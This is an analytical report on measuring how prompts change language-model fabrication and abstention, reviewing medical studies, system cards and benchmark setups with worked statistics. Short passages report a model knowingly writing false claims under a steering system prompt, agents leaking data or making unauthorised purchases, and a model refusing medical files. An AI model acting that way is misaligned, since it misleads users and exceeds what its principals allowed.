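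Turning reasoning on made several models abstain more in Zhao, Hooi and Ng's SimpleQA tests, but those questions had answers and most of the prompts invited the models to say "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different weights, so their result doesn't show that a chain-of-thought prompt reduces abstention.

The models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models carry internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. If so, part of the problem is how models respond to signs of uncertainty, which a prompt may be able to change. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt describing when a model should not answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing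 needless abstentions. They still consider it unlikely to fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Setting a confidence target

The instruction "Abstain if unsure" doesn't specify how sure the model has to be. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A deployer could put the same rule in a system prompt.

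To see why this penalty matches the target, let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering beats abstaining if its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

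The rule works only if the model can estimate p. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will still answer when the target is 75%, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model at several targets and comparing its rates of correct and false answers. A model that follows the rule should abstain more as the target rises, and at each target, the fraction of its attempted answers that are correct should exceed t.

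Abstaining also allows a model to avoid the theoretical minimum rate of fabrication, but the theory doesn't show that a particular sentence in the prompt will make it abstain on the right questions.

### Counting abstentions

A deployer can't judge an abstention instruction by the model's fabrication rate alone. In this invented example, a model is asked 100 questions before and after the deployer adds the instruction.

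| | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66.7% |
| After | 52 | 18 | 30 | 74.3% |

The fabrication rate falls from 30% to 18%, and accuracy among attempted answers rises from 60/90 to 52/70, but users get 8 fewer correct answers. If the instruction only changed which answers the model withheld, the 20 new abstentions replaced 12 false answers and 8 correct ones.

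Some of the improvement would occur even if the model could not recognise false answers. If it had withheld 20 of its 90 answers at random, it would have removed about 7 false ones and 13 correct ones. The fabrication rate would have fallen to about 23%, while accuracy among attempted answers would have stayed at 66.7%. The rise to 74.3% shows that the model withheld false answers more often than chance would predict.

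Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a false answer. Since 40% of the withheld answers were correct, withholding them improves the score for any confidence target above 40%. With a target of 75%, each false answer loses 3 points, and the total score improves from 60 − 30 × 3 = −30 to 52 − 18 × 3 = −2. A model that abstained on every question would still score higher, with 0.

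On Llama 3.1 8B, VeriFY gave 17.4 more correct answers and 7.6 more false ones per 100 questions than the run-time check. By the same calculation, VeriFY is the better choice if the penalty for a false answer is less than about 2.3 times the credit for a correct one (a confidence target of about 70%). Above that target, the run-time check is better, even though it withholds many correct answers.

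Models often differ widely in how often they abstain. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave responses that matched the subject's description 38.8% of the time. But Llama fabricated 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from another benchmark, HalluLens. On one task, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but it refused 56.8% of the questions it should have answered.

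Abstention can also distort a measurement of prompt sensitivity. If a prompt made the model decline every question, the fabrication rate would be zero under every wording, and the prompt would appear to solve both problems even though users got no answers. Less extreme instructions can have a similar but smaller effect, so a smaller gap in fabrication rates between wordings may mean only that the model answers less often.

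## Evidence from medicine and from systems in use

In several medical studies, doctors grade a model's answers to prompts like those a hospital might use. These studies test warning prompts, which tell the model not to invent or assume anything, and reasoning prompts, which tell it to work in steps. A warning can reduce fabrication without any extra reasoning, so a study that introduces both together can't show which one helped.

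### Warnings against false details

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested a warning prompt on 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Six models responded to each case under three conditions (default settings, a warning prompt, and temperature set to zero), which gave 5,400 responses. A response counted as a fabrication if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

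The warning told the models to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. It lowered the average fabrication rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. This is good evidence that a warning helps when the question contains a falsehood. But every case contained one, so the rates don't measure whether the warning also made models needlessly doubt genuine findings.

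Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. If a model's most likely response is to accept the invented disease, a temperature of zero only makes it do so more consistently. Temperature also mattered little in a task without planted errors. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.4% at every temperature tested from 0 to 1.5.

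### Step-by-step prompts on medical questions

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested a warning and a reasoning prompt separately on Med-HALT, a benchmark with seven tasks. Three test reasoning, such as whether a model can identify a nonsense question or one with no correct option. The other four test recall of articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, for example by giving an article's ID number and asking for its title.

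In the first version of the study, the models received the bare question, the question after a system prompt that discouraged fabrication, or the question followed by "Let's think step by step." Two further conditions supplied retrieved medical knowledge or internet search results. The system prompt and the step-by-step prompt both generally helped. Recent models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, started with better scores and improved moderately but consistently with the step-by-step prompt. Kim and colleagues write that the two prompts often worked together, but none of the five conditions they describe combines them.

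A revised version covers 11 models and reports that chain-of-thought prompting reduced fabrication in 86.4% of comparisons. That percentage doesn't measure how large the reductions were. The researchers can't have counted one comparison per model and task, because that would give 77 comparisons, and no whole number out of 77 comes to 86.4% (66 is 85.7% and 67 is 87.0%). They must have grouped the comparisons in some other way, and a result of 19 out of 22 would fit.

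The scoring in the first version makes it hard to translate the results into a fabrication rate. A correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 0.25, so a model with accuracy a scored

S = a − 0.25(1 − a) = 1.25a − 0.25

Because the formula has no separate value for an abstention, it penalises "I don't know" as much as an invented title when a model is asked for the title of article 12345678. Reasoning can't derive a title from an ID number, so abstaining is often the most honest response on the recall tasks.

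Kim and colleagues also used software to measure how close each reply was in meaning to the correct answer and to the question, then averaged the two scores. A reply could score higher just by restating the question before answering, which may favour step-by-step replies.

### Clinical notes checked by doctors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors grade notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments on the same transcripts, mostly to see how changes to the prompt or workflow affected the notes. The initial prompts came from the team's own product.

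Fifty doctors helped grade the notes. Two of them compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence as a fabrication if the transcript did not support it, and recorded relevant information that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table compares three of the experiments.

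| Errors in 25 notes | Structured prompt | Revised structured prompt | Facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major fabrications | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The revised prompt used a new template and added instructions to include all important negative findings (such as the absence of a fever) and to mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. Both prompts forbade adding anything not in the transcript, so this warning can't explain the improvement. The first prompt even had more dramatic wording, describing every decision as "life or death".

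The drop from 4 major fabrications to 1 is also weak evidence. If the prompts were equally good and the errors independent, five errors would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 about 38% of the time. The drop in omissions is harder to attribute to chance.

A chain-of-thought prompt produced the worst result in the table. It told the model to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. These 54 fabrications are more than a quarter of the 191 that the doctors found in all 18 experiments.

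The second step appears to have received the extracted facts instead of the transcript, so this result does not show that reasoning steps generally harm clinical notes. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting keeps the original text x in the prompt alongside the reasoning z, but here the note came from something closer to p(note | z, θ). If the extracted facts omitted who had a symptom or whether the doctor had ruled it out, the model could not check the transcript and might guess. A deployer who splits a task into steps should therefore keep the source text available at each step.

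Other changes improved the notes but did little to reduce fabrication. Over four versions of a prompt that asked for output in a fixed data format, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, but fabrications fell only from 4 to 3. The team repeatedly revised its prompts after seeing results on the same 25 transcripts, so the best versions may do less well on new ones.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. They cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But the revised structured prompt still left 84 omissions in 25 notes, including minor ones, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly better than the human average. Different people also graded the two sets of notes.

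The experiments say little about prompt sensitivity. Successive prompts asked for different content and formats, so they were not meaning-preserving changes.

### Three prompts for reading chest X-rays

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find tubes and catheters on chest X-rays. They tested 103 images with three prompts. The baseline prompt gave definitions and rules, a short prompt left out most of the rules, and a reasoning prompt told the model to consider each device in turn before answering. The table shows the lowest and highest share of devices that a model detected under the three prompts.

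| Model | Device | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Breathing tube | 32 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | Feeding tube | 24 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Feeding tube | 47 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feeding tube | 54 | 73 |

For GPT-4o and breathing tubes, the short prompt gave the lowest figure and the reasoning prompt the highest. Written reasoning can't explain that gap, because the reasoning prompt told the models to reason internally and output only a block of structured data. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning phase, so it had nowhere to write any steps, and z, in the notation used earlier, was empty.

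The experiment can test whether extra instructions help, but not whether writing out observations would. The reasoning prompt named anatomical landmarks, such as where the breathing tube lies relative to the point where the windpipe divides, which may have told the model what to look for. The other two models may have produced hidden reasoning, depending on their providers' default settings, which Güzel and colleagues did not change.

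A higher detection rate can also come with more fabrication. A model that reported every device on every image would miss none. In the main test of 4,813 images, models given the baseline prompt reported a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein, on 72% to 92% of the images that did not have one. Gains in detection are therefore hard to interpret without the number of false reports under the same prompt.

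The prompts' effects varied by device. The short prompt raised detection of Swan–Ganz catheters, which measure pressure in the heart and lungs, from 40% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 70% for Gemini. All four rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests the sample contained only about ten such catheters. The reasoning prompt sometimes reduced their detection.

Some of the variation between prompts was probably random. Güzel and colleagues gave each model another set of 50 images three times with the baseline prompt and measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

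κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two runs agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For feeding tubes, the average kappa was 0.79 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o reported a feeding tube on half the images in each run, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two runs agreed on 60% of the images. Random changes to individual answers partly cancel out in a detection rate, so they are unlikely to explain a rise from 24% to 85%, though they could explain much of a smaller difference.

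### Where a 38% reduction came from

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and report that a method called Chain-of-Medical-Thought reduced "catastrophic" hallucinations by 38%. Kim and colleagues give the same figure in a list of prompting strategies. Both cite *CoMT* by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who changed the weights by training the models further on reorganised medical reports and did not test a prompt.

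Jiang and colleagues created the training data by having GPT-4 divide existing X-ray reports into answers to six questions. The questions began with the type of image and the organs shown, and ended with symptoms and the patient's overall condition. Each question included the answers to the earlier ones. The team then trained five models on this data and compared them with the same models trained on the original reports or on paraphrases of them.

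The 38% figure is not in the text or tables of *CoMT*. It probably comes from a chart of how much each type of fabrication changed, since Jiang and colleagues say that catastrophic fabrications, meaning invented or omitted diseases, fell the most. Their main measure is the MediHall score, which gives each sentence 0 for a catastrophic error, 0.3 for the wrong type of disease, 0.6 for a wrong detail such as size or location, and 1 if it is correct. A report's score is the average over its sentences.

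Compared with training on the original reports, the new method raised the average score by between 0.019 and 0.078 across the five models and two datasets. This is compatible with a 38% reduction in catastrophic errors. If 13% of sentences had such an error and 38% of those became correct, the score would rise by 0.13 × 0.38, or about 0.05. A 38% reduction sounds much more impressive than a gain of five points on a 100-point scale, but a deployer can't use either figure to predict what to expect from a new prompt.

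### Comparing reductions between studies

Basu and Huynh did not statistically combine the results of the 44 studies they reviewed, because the designs and measures differed too much. Their table of methods nevertheless has a single column for "reduction in hallucinations", and readers may treat the figures in it as comparable. In the text of the review, they describe several of these figures as something other than reductions in hallucinations.

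| Method | Figure in the table | What the text says it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | 30–50% | Reduction in factual errors |
| Self-reflection | 20–35% | Improvement in factual accuracy |
| Chain-of-Medical-Thought | 38% | Reduction in catastrophic errors |
| Human review | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |
| Red teaming (deliberately provoking errors) | 20–40% | Improvement in detecting fabrications |

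These quantities can differ greatly even for the same result. If a method raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the column could list it as 50% (the reduction in errors), 12.5% (the relative gain in accuracy) or 90% (the final accuracy).

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that average hallucination rates in advice on treating strokes fell from 33.6% with a single model to 20.6% when several model-based agents shared the work. This relative reduction of 39% is almost the same as the figure for Chain-of-Medical-Thought, but the two figures describe very different changes. The multiagent study changed the workflow, while the Chain-of-Medical-Thought study retrained the models, and they counted different errors in different tasks.

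Whether a study counts fabrications by sentence or by note matters just as much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' study, where 191 of 12,999 sentences contained a fabrication. Those sentences came from 450 notes, so if no note had more than one such sentence, 42% of the notes contained a fabrication. That percentage would matter more to a doctor who has to sign the whole note.

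Even when studies count fabrications in the same unit, a false citation counts as much as a false dose. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) raise this objection in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* and sort fabrications in orthodontic advice by what could happen if a clinician acted on them. Asgari and colleagues' results show why sorting by severity is useful. They found more omissions than fabrications, but 44% of the fabrications were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

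### What providers advise

Google, like OpenAI, has discouraged step-by-step instructions for reasoning models. When it introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, its developer guide suggested that people who had used chain-of-thought prompts to make Gemini 2.5 reason should try a high thinking level and simpler prompts instead. Anthropic's 2025 advice on extended thinking was more permissive, telling developers to start with general instructions and add step-by-step ones if the results were unsatisfactory.

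OpenAI's and Google's advice is consistent with the very small gain that Ma and Hewitt measured on factual questions. But the advice is about performance in general and does not show how a prompt affects fabrication or prompt sensitivity. It also addresses how the model should reason, so a deployer can follow it and still tell the model to rely only on a supplied document or to abstain when the document lacks the answer.

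### A test of voting information

Tests of finished products show what errors users may encounter, but usually not which part of the product causes them. NPR's "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026) describes one such test from before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested, and 14% of their October answers about the logistics of voting were wrong or out of date. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

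Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This objection is reasonable, since a company's web product can include a system prompt, search tools and filters that a request through the developer interface lacks. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. If so, the interface probably does not explain most of Claude's errors.

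The similar results do not show that Claude's system prompt has no effect, because the two interfaces can differ in several ways that can offset each other. For example, a search tool might remove some outdated answers while a system prompt that encourages fuller replies adds other errors. A large gap between the interfaces would have been just as ambiguous, because the search tool alone could have caused it.

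Comparing Claude with ChatGPT is harder still, because the models have different weights as well as different instructions and tools. Güzel and colleagues had a similar problem with X-rays. Claude failed to process 122 of 5,000 images, mostly because it refused to review medical files. They attribute GPT-4o's lack of such refusals to an instruction not to refuse in its system message. But Gemini received no such instruction and didn't refuse either, so GPT-4o might have complied without it.

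Improvements over time raise the same difficulty. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If a later test found fewer errors, the cause could be a new prompt, a new model, better search results or clearer information on election offices' websites as the vote approached.

To isolate the effect of a prompt, a tester would have to change only the relevant sentence of the system prompt and keep the questions, the dated model version, the tools and the day the same, running each version of the prompt several times. An outside group can do this through a developer interface, where it writes the system prompt itself, but not on a company's website, where the company's own instructions remain in place.

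## How to report a prompt's effect beside a model evaluation

A model's fabrication rate is the share of its answers that contain fabrications, for example 20%, while a prompt's effect is the difference between two such rates, for example a drop of 5 percentage points on that model. Both figures depend on the model version, the prompt, the questions and the grader, but they are subject to different errors.

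### Levels and differences

A model's score on test questions applies to a company's customers only if the customers ask similar questions. The difference in score between two prompts depends somewhat less on this similarity, because both prompts are tested on the same questions, but a prompt that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for questions about birthdays.

Grading errors also distort the two figures differently. Suppose a grader marks a share a of acceptable responses as false and misses a share b of the false ones. If the true fabrication rate is r, the measured rate is

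r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

With a = 5% and b = 10%, a true rate of 20% measures as 22%, and a true rate of 15% measures as 17.75%. The measured difference is 4.25 points instead of 5. The constant part of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the rest multiplies the true difference by 1 − a − b.

This works only if the grader treats the answers to both prompts alike, and answers can get better grades just for being longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Without such a correction, a chain-of-thought prompt that makes the visible answer longer could raise the score without making the answer more accurate.

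The main weakness of a difference is that it may not hold after a model update. The same system card has an example, although it concerns risky actions and not fabrication. OpenAI tested its models as agents in workplace software, where they could cause harm such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

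| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy (%) | With the policy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 | −10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |

A deployer who had measured a 10.8-point reduction on GPT-5.6 Sol could not have expected the same from GPT-6 Astra, whose rate could fall by at most 3.4 points. Reporting the effect as a percentage would not have helped, because the relative reduction also fell, from 57% on Sol to 12% on Astra. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so Astra's 0.4-point reduction may be due to chance.

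An effect measured on ordinary questions may also disappear when a user writes something unusual. A customer who adds "and don't tell me you're not sure" is asking the model to ignore an instruction to abstain. A false detail in the message can also undermine the prompt. When Omar and colleagues put an invented detail in every patient case, models with a warning prompt still elaborated on it in 44% of their responses.

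### What two system cards record

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are both from September 2026. The table lists what each company discloses when reporting its main test of factual accuracy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
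|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Questions | Public part of AA-Omniscience | ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors |
| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reasoning setting | Not stated | Several compared |
| Search | None | Not stated |
| Abstentions | Graded separately | Not stated |
| Different wordings | None reported | None reported |

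Neither company gives enough detail for a deployer to work out how much of the result depends on the prompt. Anthropic's separate grade for abstentions is particularly useful because its headline figure, the net score (correct minus incorrect), doesn't show them. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. A model could get that score with 70% correct and 13% incorrect answers, or with 60% correct and 3% incorrect, in which case it would fabricate less than a quarter as often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so the two models had similar net scores but different fabrication rates.

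The choice of measure can also change a model's rank. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on a measure of how often models abstain instead of answering wrongly.

OpenAI measured how often a response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error that the user had flagged. It warns that the rates should be much higher than in normal use, because the conversations were chosen for their errors. Older OpenAI models made the flagged errors, so the selection also puts any of those models in the comparison at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, but some of that gap may come from this selection.

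Both companies do measure the effect of prompts on other behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. When OpenAI tested whether its models misled users, it left out the standard developer prompt that its products include to prevent this. That isolates the model's own tendencies, but users of those products would presumably be misled less often.

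A system prompt can also make a model less truthful. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 did worse than the company's other recent models on MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The decline came from system prompts that steered it towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them low-harm. A model may therefore fabricate more under a deployer's instructions than it does when tested with a neutral prompt.

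In a deployed product, it can even be unclear which model answered. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests for Fable 5.1 to a weaker model, and Anthropic ran its factual test on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had trouble because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Testers should log which model answered each question, because a change in routing may otherwise look like an effect of the prompt.

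Both cards also went out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared in November, about ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### How far a setup can move a score

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, shows how much a score can depend on the test setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a "provider adapter", a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The gap was even larger for the previous version.

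| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |

The model update added 7.6 points on the standard setup, while changing the setup added about four to five times as much. On the adapted setup, the update seems to have added almost nothing, because GPT-6 Astra was already close to the maximum. Anyone comparing GPT-6 Astra's standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score would credit the update with 37 points.

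The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and gives the cost of the 62.7% run as $26,000. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that this run used maximum reasoning effort, so a low effort setting can't explain the lower score.

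The fair description of GPT-6 Astra's result is that the model scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in the other direction by crediting the harness instead, because the standard score also came from a harness, and neither harness can solve a puzzle without a model.

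ARC-AGI-3 tasks require a model to explore and plan rather than state facts, so they don't test fabrication. A harness can also change the model's memory as well as its instructions. The 30-point gap is a reason to name the setup beside any score, but it can't be used to estimate how much a new prompt would change a fabrication rate.

### Why report both a standard prompt and a deployed one

Giving every model the same standard prompt makes the models comparable, because no developer gains from having spent longer on its prompt. It also lets anyone repeat the test. But customers never see the standard prompt, and it may suit some models better than others.

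*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models on four benchmarks with three types of prompt and found that the models' ranking changed with the prompt. A ranking from one standard prompt may therefore not hold for another. Phi-4-Reasoning also did badly on mathematics, partly because the shared scoring program could not find a final answer in its replies. A deployer might fix that with one line about format in the prompt, so the standard score understates what the model could do in a product.

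A score measured with the best deployed prompt is more relevant because it is closer to what customers will experience. It is less useful for comparing models, because one company may have tuned its prompt for months while another wrote one in an afternoon. Companies may also keep their prompts private or change them without notice. A prompt tuned on the test questions will probably do worse on new ones.

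Reporting both the standard and the deployed results answers each objection. Buyers can use the standard results to choose between models and the deployed results to estimate what their customers will encounter. The difference between the two measures the prompt's effect on that model. OpenAI already reports its results for the confirmation policy this way and labels the version that users get by default. Those results would be more informative with uncertainty intervals and several wordings of the policy.

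Manik and Wang's results also show why a buyer needs more than a score. Gemma-4-26B-A4B with a direct prompt had the highest weighted average across the four benchmarks, 0.776. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B reached 0.758 with worked examples of reasoning in its prompt, and it needed less memory. On a larger sample, the two scored 0.765 and 0.749. A company with limited hardware could reasonably choose the smaller model, but it would see that option only if the report gave the prompt and memory use beside each score.

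### What existing guidance asks for

Medicine has two relevant reporting guidelines, both from 2025. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, covers medical studies that use language models. It recommends reporting the model's name and version, how the researchers designed the prompts, and settings such as temperature. CHART covers studies of health advice from chatbots. It recommends reporting the prompts, the dates of the queries, and whether the researchers started a new chat for each query.

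These details let another team repeat a test, and would have made many medical studies easier to interpret. But reporting guidelines govern what researchers disclose, not how they design experiments, so a study that tests one wording once can comply with both guidelines and still provide no information about prompt sensitivity.

The US standards agency, NIST, issued draft guidance in January 2026 called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers disclosure, running the tests, estimating statistical uncertainty and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The advice on limiting claims is directly relevant to whether a result supports a claim about the model or only about the prompt.

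Manik and Wang's evaluation comes closest to what a deployer needs. They report confidence intervals, response times and memory use for every combination of model, benchmark and prompt, and they publish their prompts and the code that extracts answers. But they do not test rewordings of each prompt, so what they call prompt sensitivity is the difference in results between types of prompt.

Two details of their work show why a report should include the actual prompts and questions. First, in their original version of TruthfulQA, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A. A program that always chose A would have scored 100%, and a prompt that only made a model favour the first option would have appeared to make it more truthful. After they shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 23.8%. Second, their chain-of-thought prompts for this test still told the models to output only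 the answer. A reader who saw only the label "chain-of-thought" would assume that the models had written out their reasoning.

### A report with invented numbers

All figures in this example are invented. A company tests two models on 400 factual questions. Model A answers directly, and Model B is a reasoning model. The default prompt asks for an answer and allows "I don't know". The structured prompt also allows it, but first tells the model to list the relevant facts and check them. The company writes five wordings of each prompt and runs each wording four times, which gives 8,000 responses for each combination of model and prompt.

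| Invented results | Model A, default | Model A, structured | Model B, default | Model B, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 62 | 60 | 80 | 81 |
| False (%) | 28 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Abstained (%) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| False under each wording (%) | 22, 25, 27, 30, 36 | 17, 19, 20, 21, 23 | 9, 9, 10, 10, 12 | 6, 7, 8, 10, 14 |
| Spread between wordings (points) | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
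| Cost per 1,000 answers | $2 | $7 | $9 | $11 |
| Typical wait (seconds) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the five false rates after subtracting random variation between runs, as in the crossed design described earlier. In this example, single runs of one wording have a variance of 2.

A second table gives the changes, calculated as the structured prompt's figure minus the default prompt's.

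| Invented change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers (points, 95% interval) | −8 (−11.9 to −4.1) | −1 (−3.0 to +1.0) |
| Correct answers (points) | −2 | +1 |
| Spread between wordings (points) | −3.2 | +2.0 |
| Worst wording (points) | −13 | +2 |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | +$5 | +$2 |

The company calculates the interval for the change in the average rate from paired differences. For each question, it takes the share of responses that were false under the structured prompt and subtracts the share under the default prompt. For Model A, these 400 differences average −8 points, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√400, or 2 points, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −11.9 to −4.1 points. Pairing usually gives a narrower interval than treating the two sets of responses as separate samples, because a question that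 is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the other.

The company can therefore write that the structured prompt lowered Model A's fabrication rate by 8 points on questions like these, averaged over the five wordings tested. It should add that correct answers fell by 2 points and abstentions rose by 10. It can't claim that the prompt lowers fabrication by 8 points in general, because the interval for Model B includes zero.

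A claim about wordings that the company didn't test needs a wider interval, because five other wordings might have given different averages. Across the tested wordings, the variances of the false rates for Model A's two prompts are 28.5 and 5. The choice of wordings therefore adds 28.5/5 + 5/5 = 6.7 to the squared standard error, raising it from 4 to 10.7, and the new standard error is √10.7, or about 3.3 points. With so few wordings, the multiplier also rises from 1.96 to about 2.15, and the interval becomes roughly −15 to −1 points. Model A probably benefits from the structured prompt under other wordings too, but the benefit could be very small.

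On Model A, the spread fell from 5.3 to 2.1 points, which looks like a large reduction in prompt sensitivity. The average fell by 8 points, which is a separate result.

The evidence for the smaller spread is also weaker. A standard way to compare two spreads is to divide one variance by the other, which here gives 28.5/5 = 5.7. With five wordings of each prompt, and rates that follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a ratio above 9.6 or below 1/9.6 in 5% of tests, so 5.7 is compatible with no real difference. The company can state that the five structured wordings varied less than the five default ones, but it hasn't shown that structured prompting makes Model A less sensitive to wording. With eight wordings of each, the upper threshold would fall to about 5.0, and the same ratio would exceed it. Detecting a change in the spread can therefore take more wordings than detecting a change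 in the average.

The increase on Model B calls for the same caution. Its ratio of 10/1.5, or 6.7, is also below 9.6, so the company should describe the larger spread as a warning sign and test more wordings.

With the structured prompt, the highest false rate among the five wordings fell from 36% to 23% on Model A. On Model B, it rose from 12% to 14%, although the average fell by a percentage point. On these figures, a company that has to guarantee a maximum false rate would have no reason to adopt the structured prompt for Model B. An untested wording could also do worse than these five. If the five are a random sample of the wordings the company might use, the next one has a one-in-six chance of doing worse than all of them.

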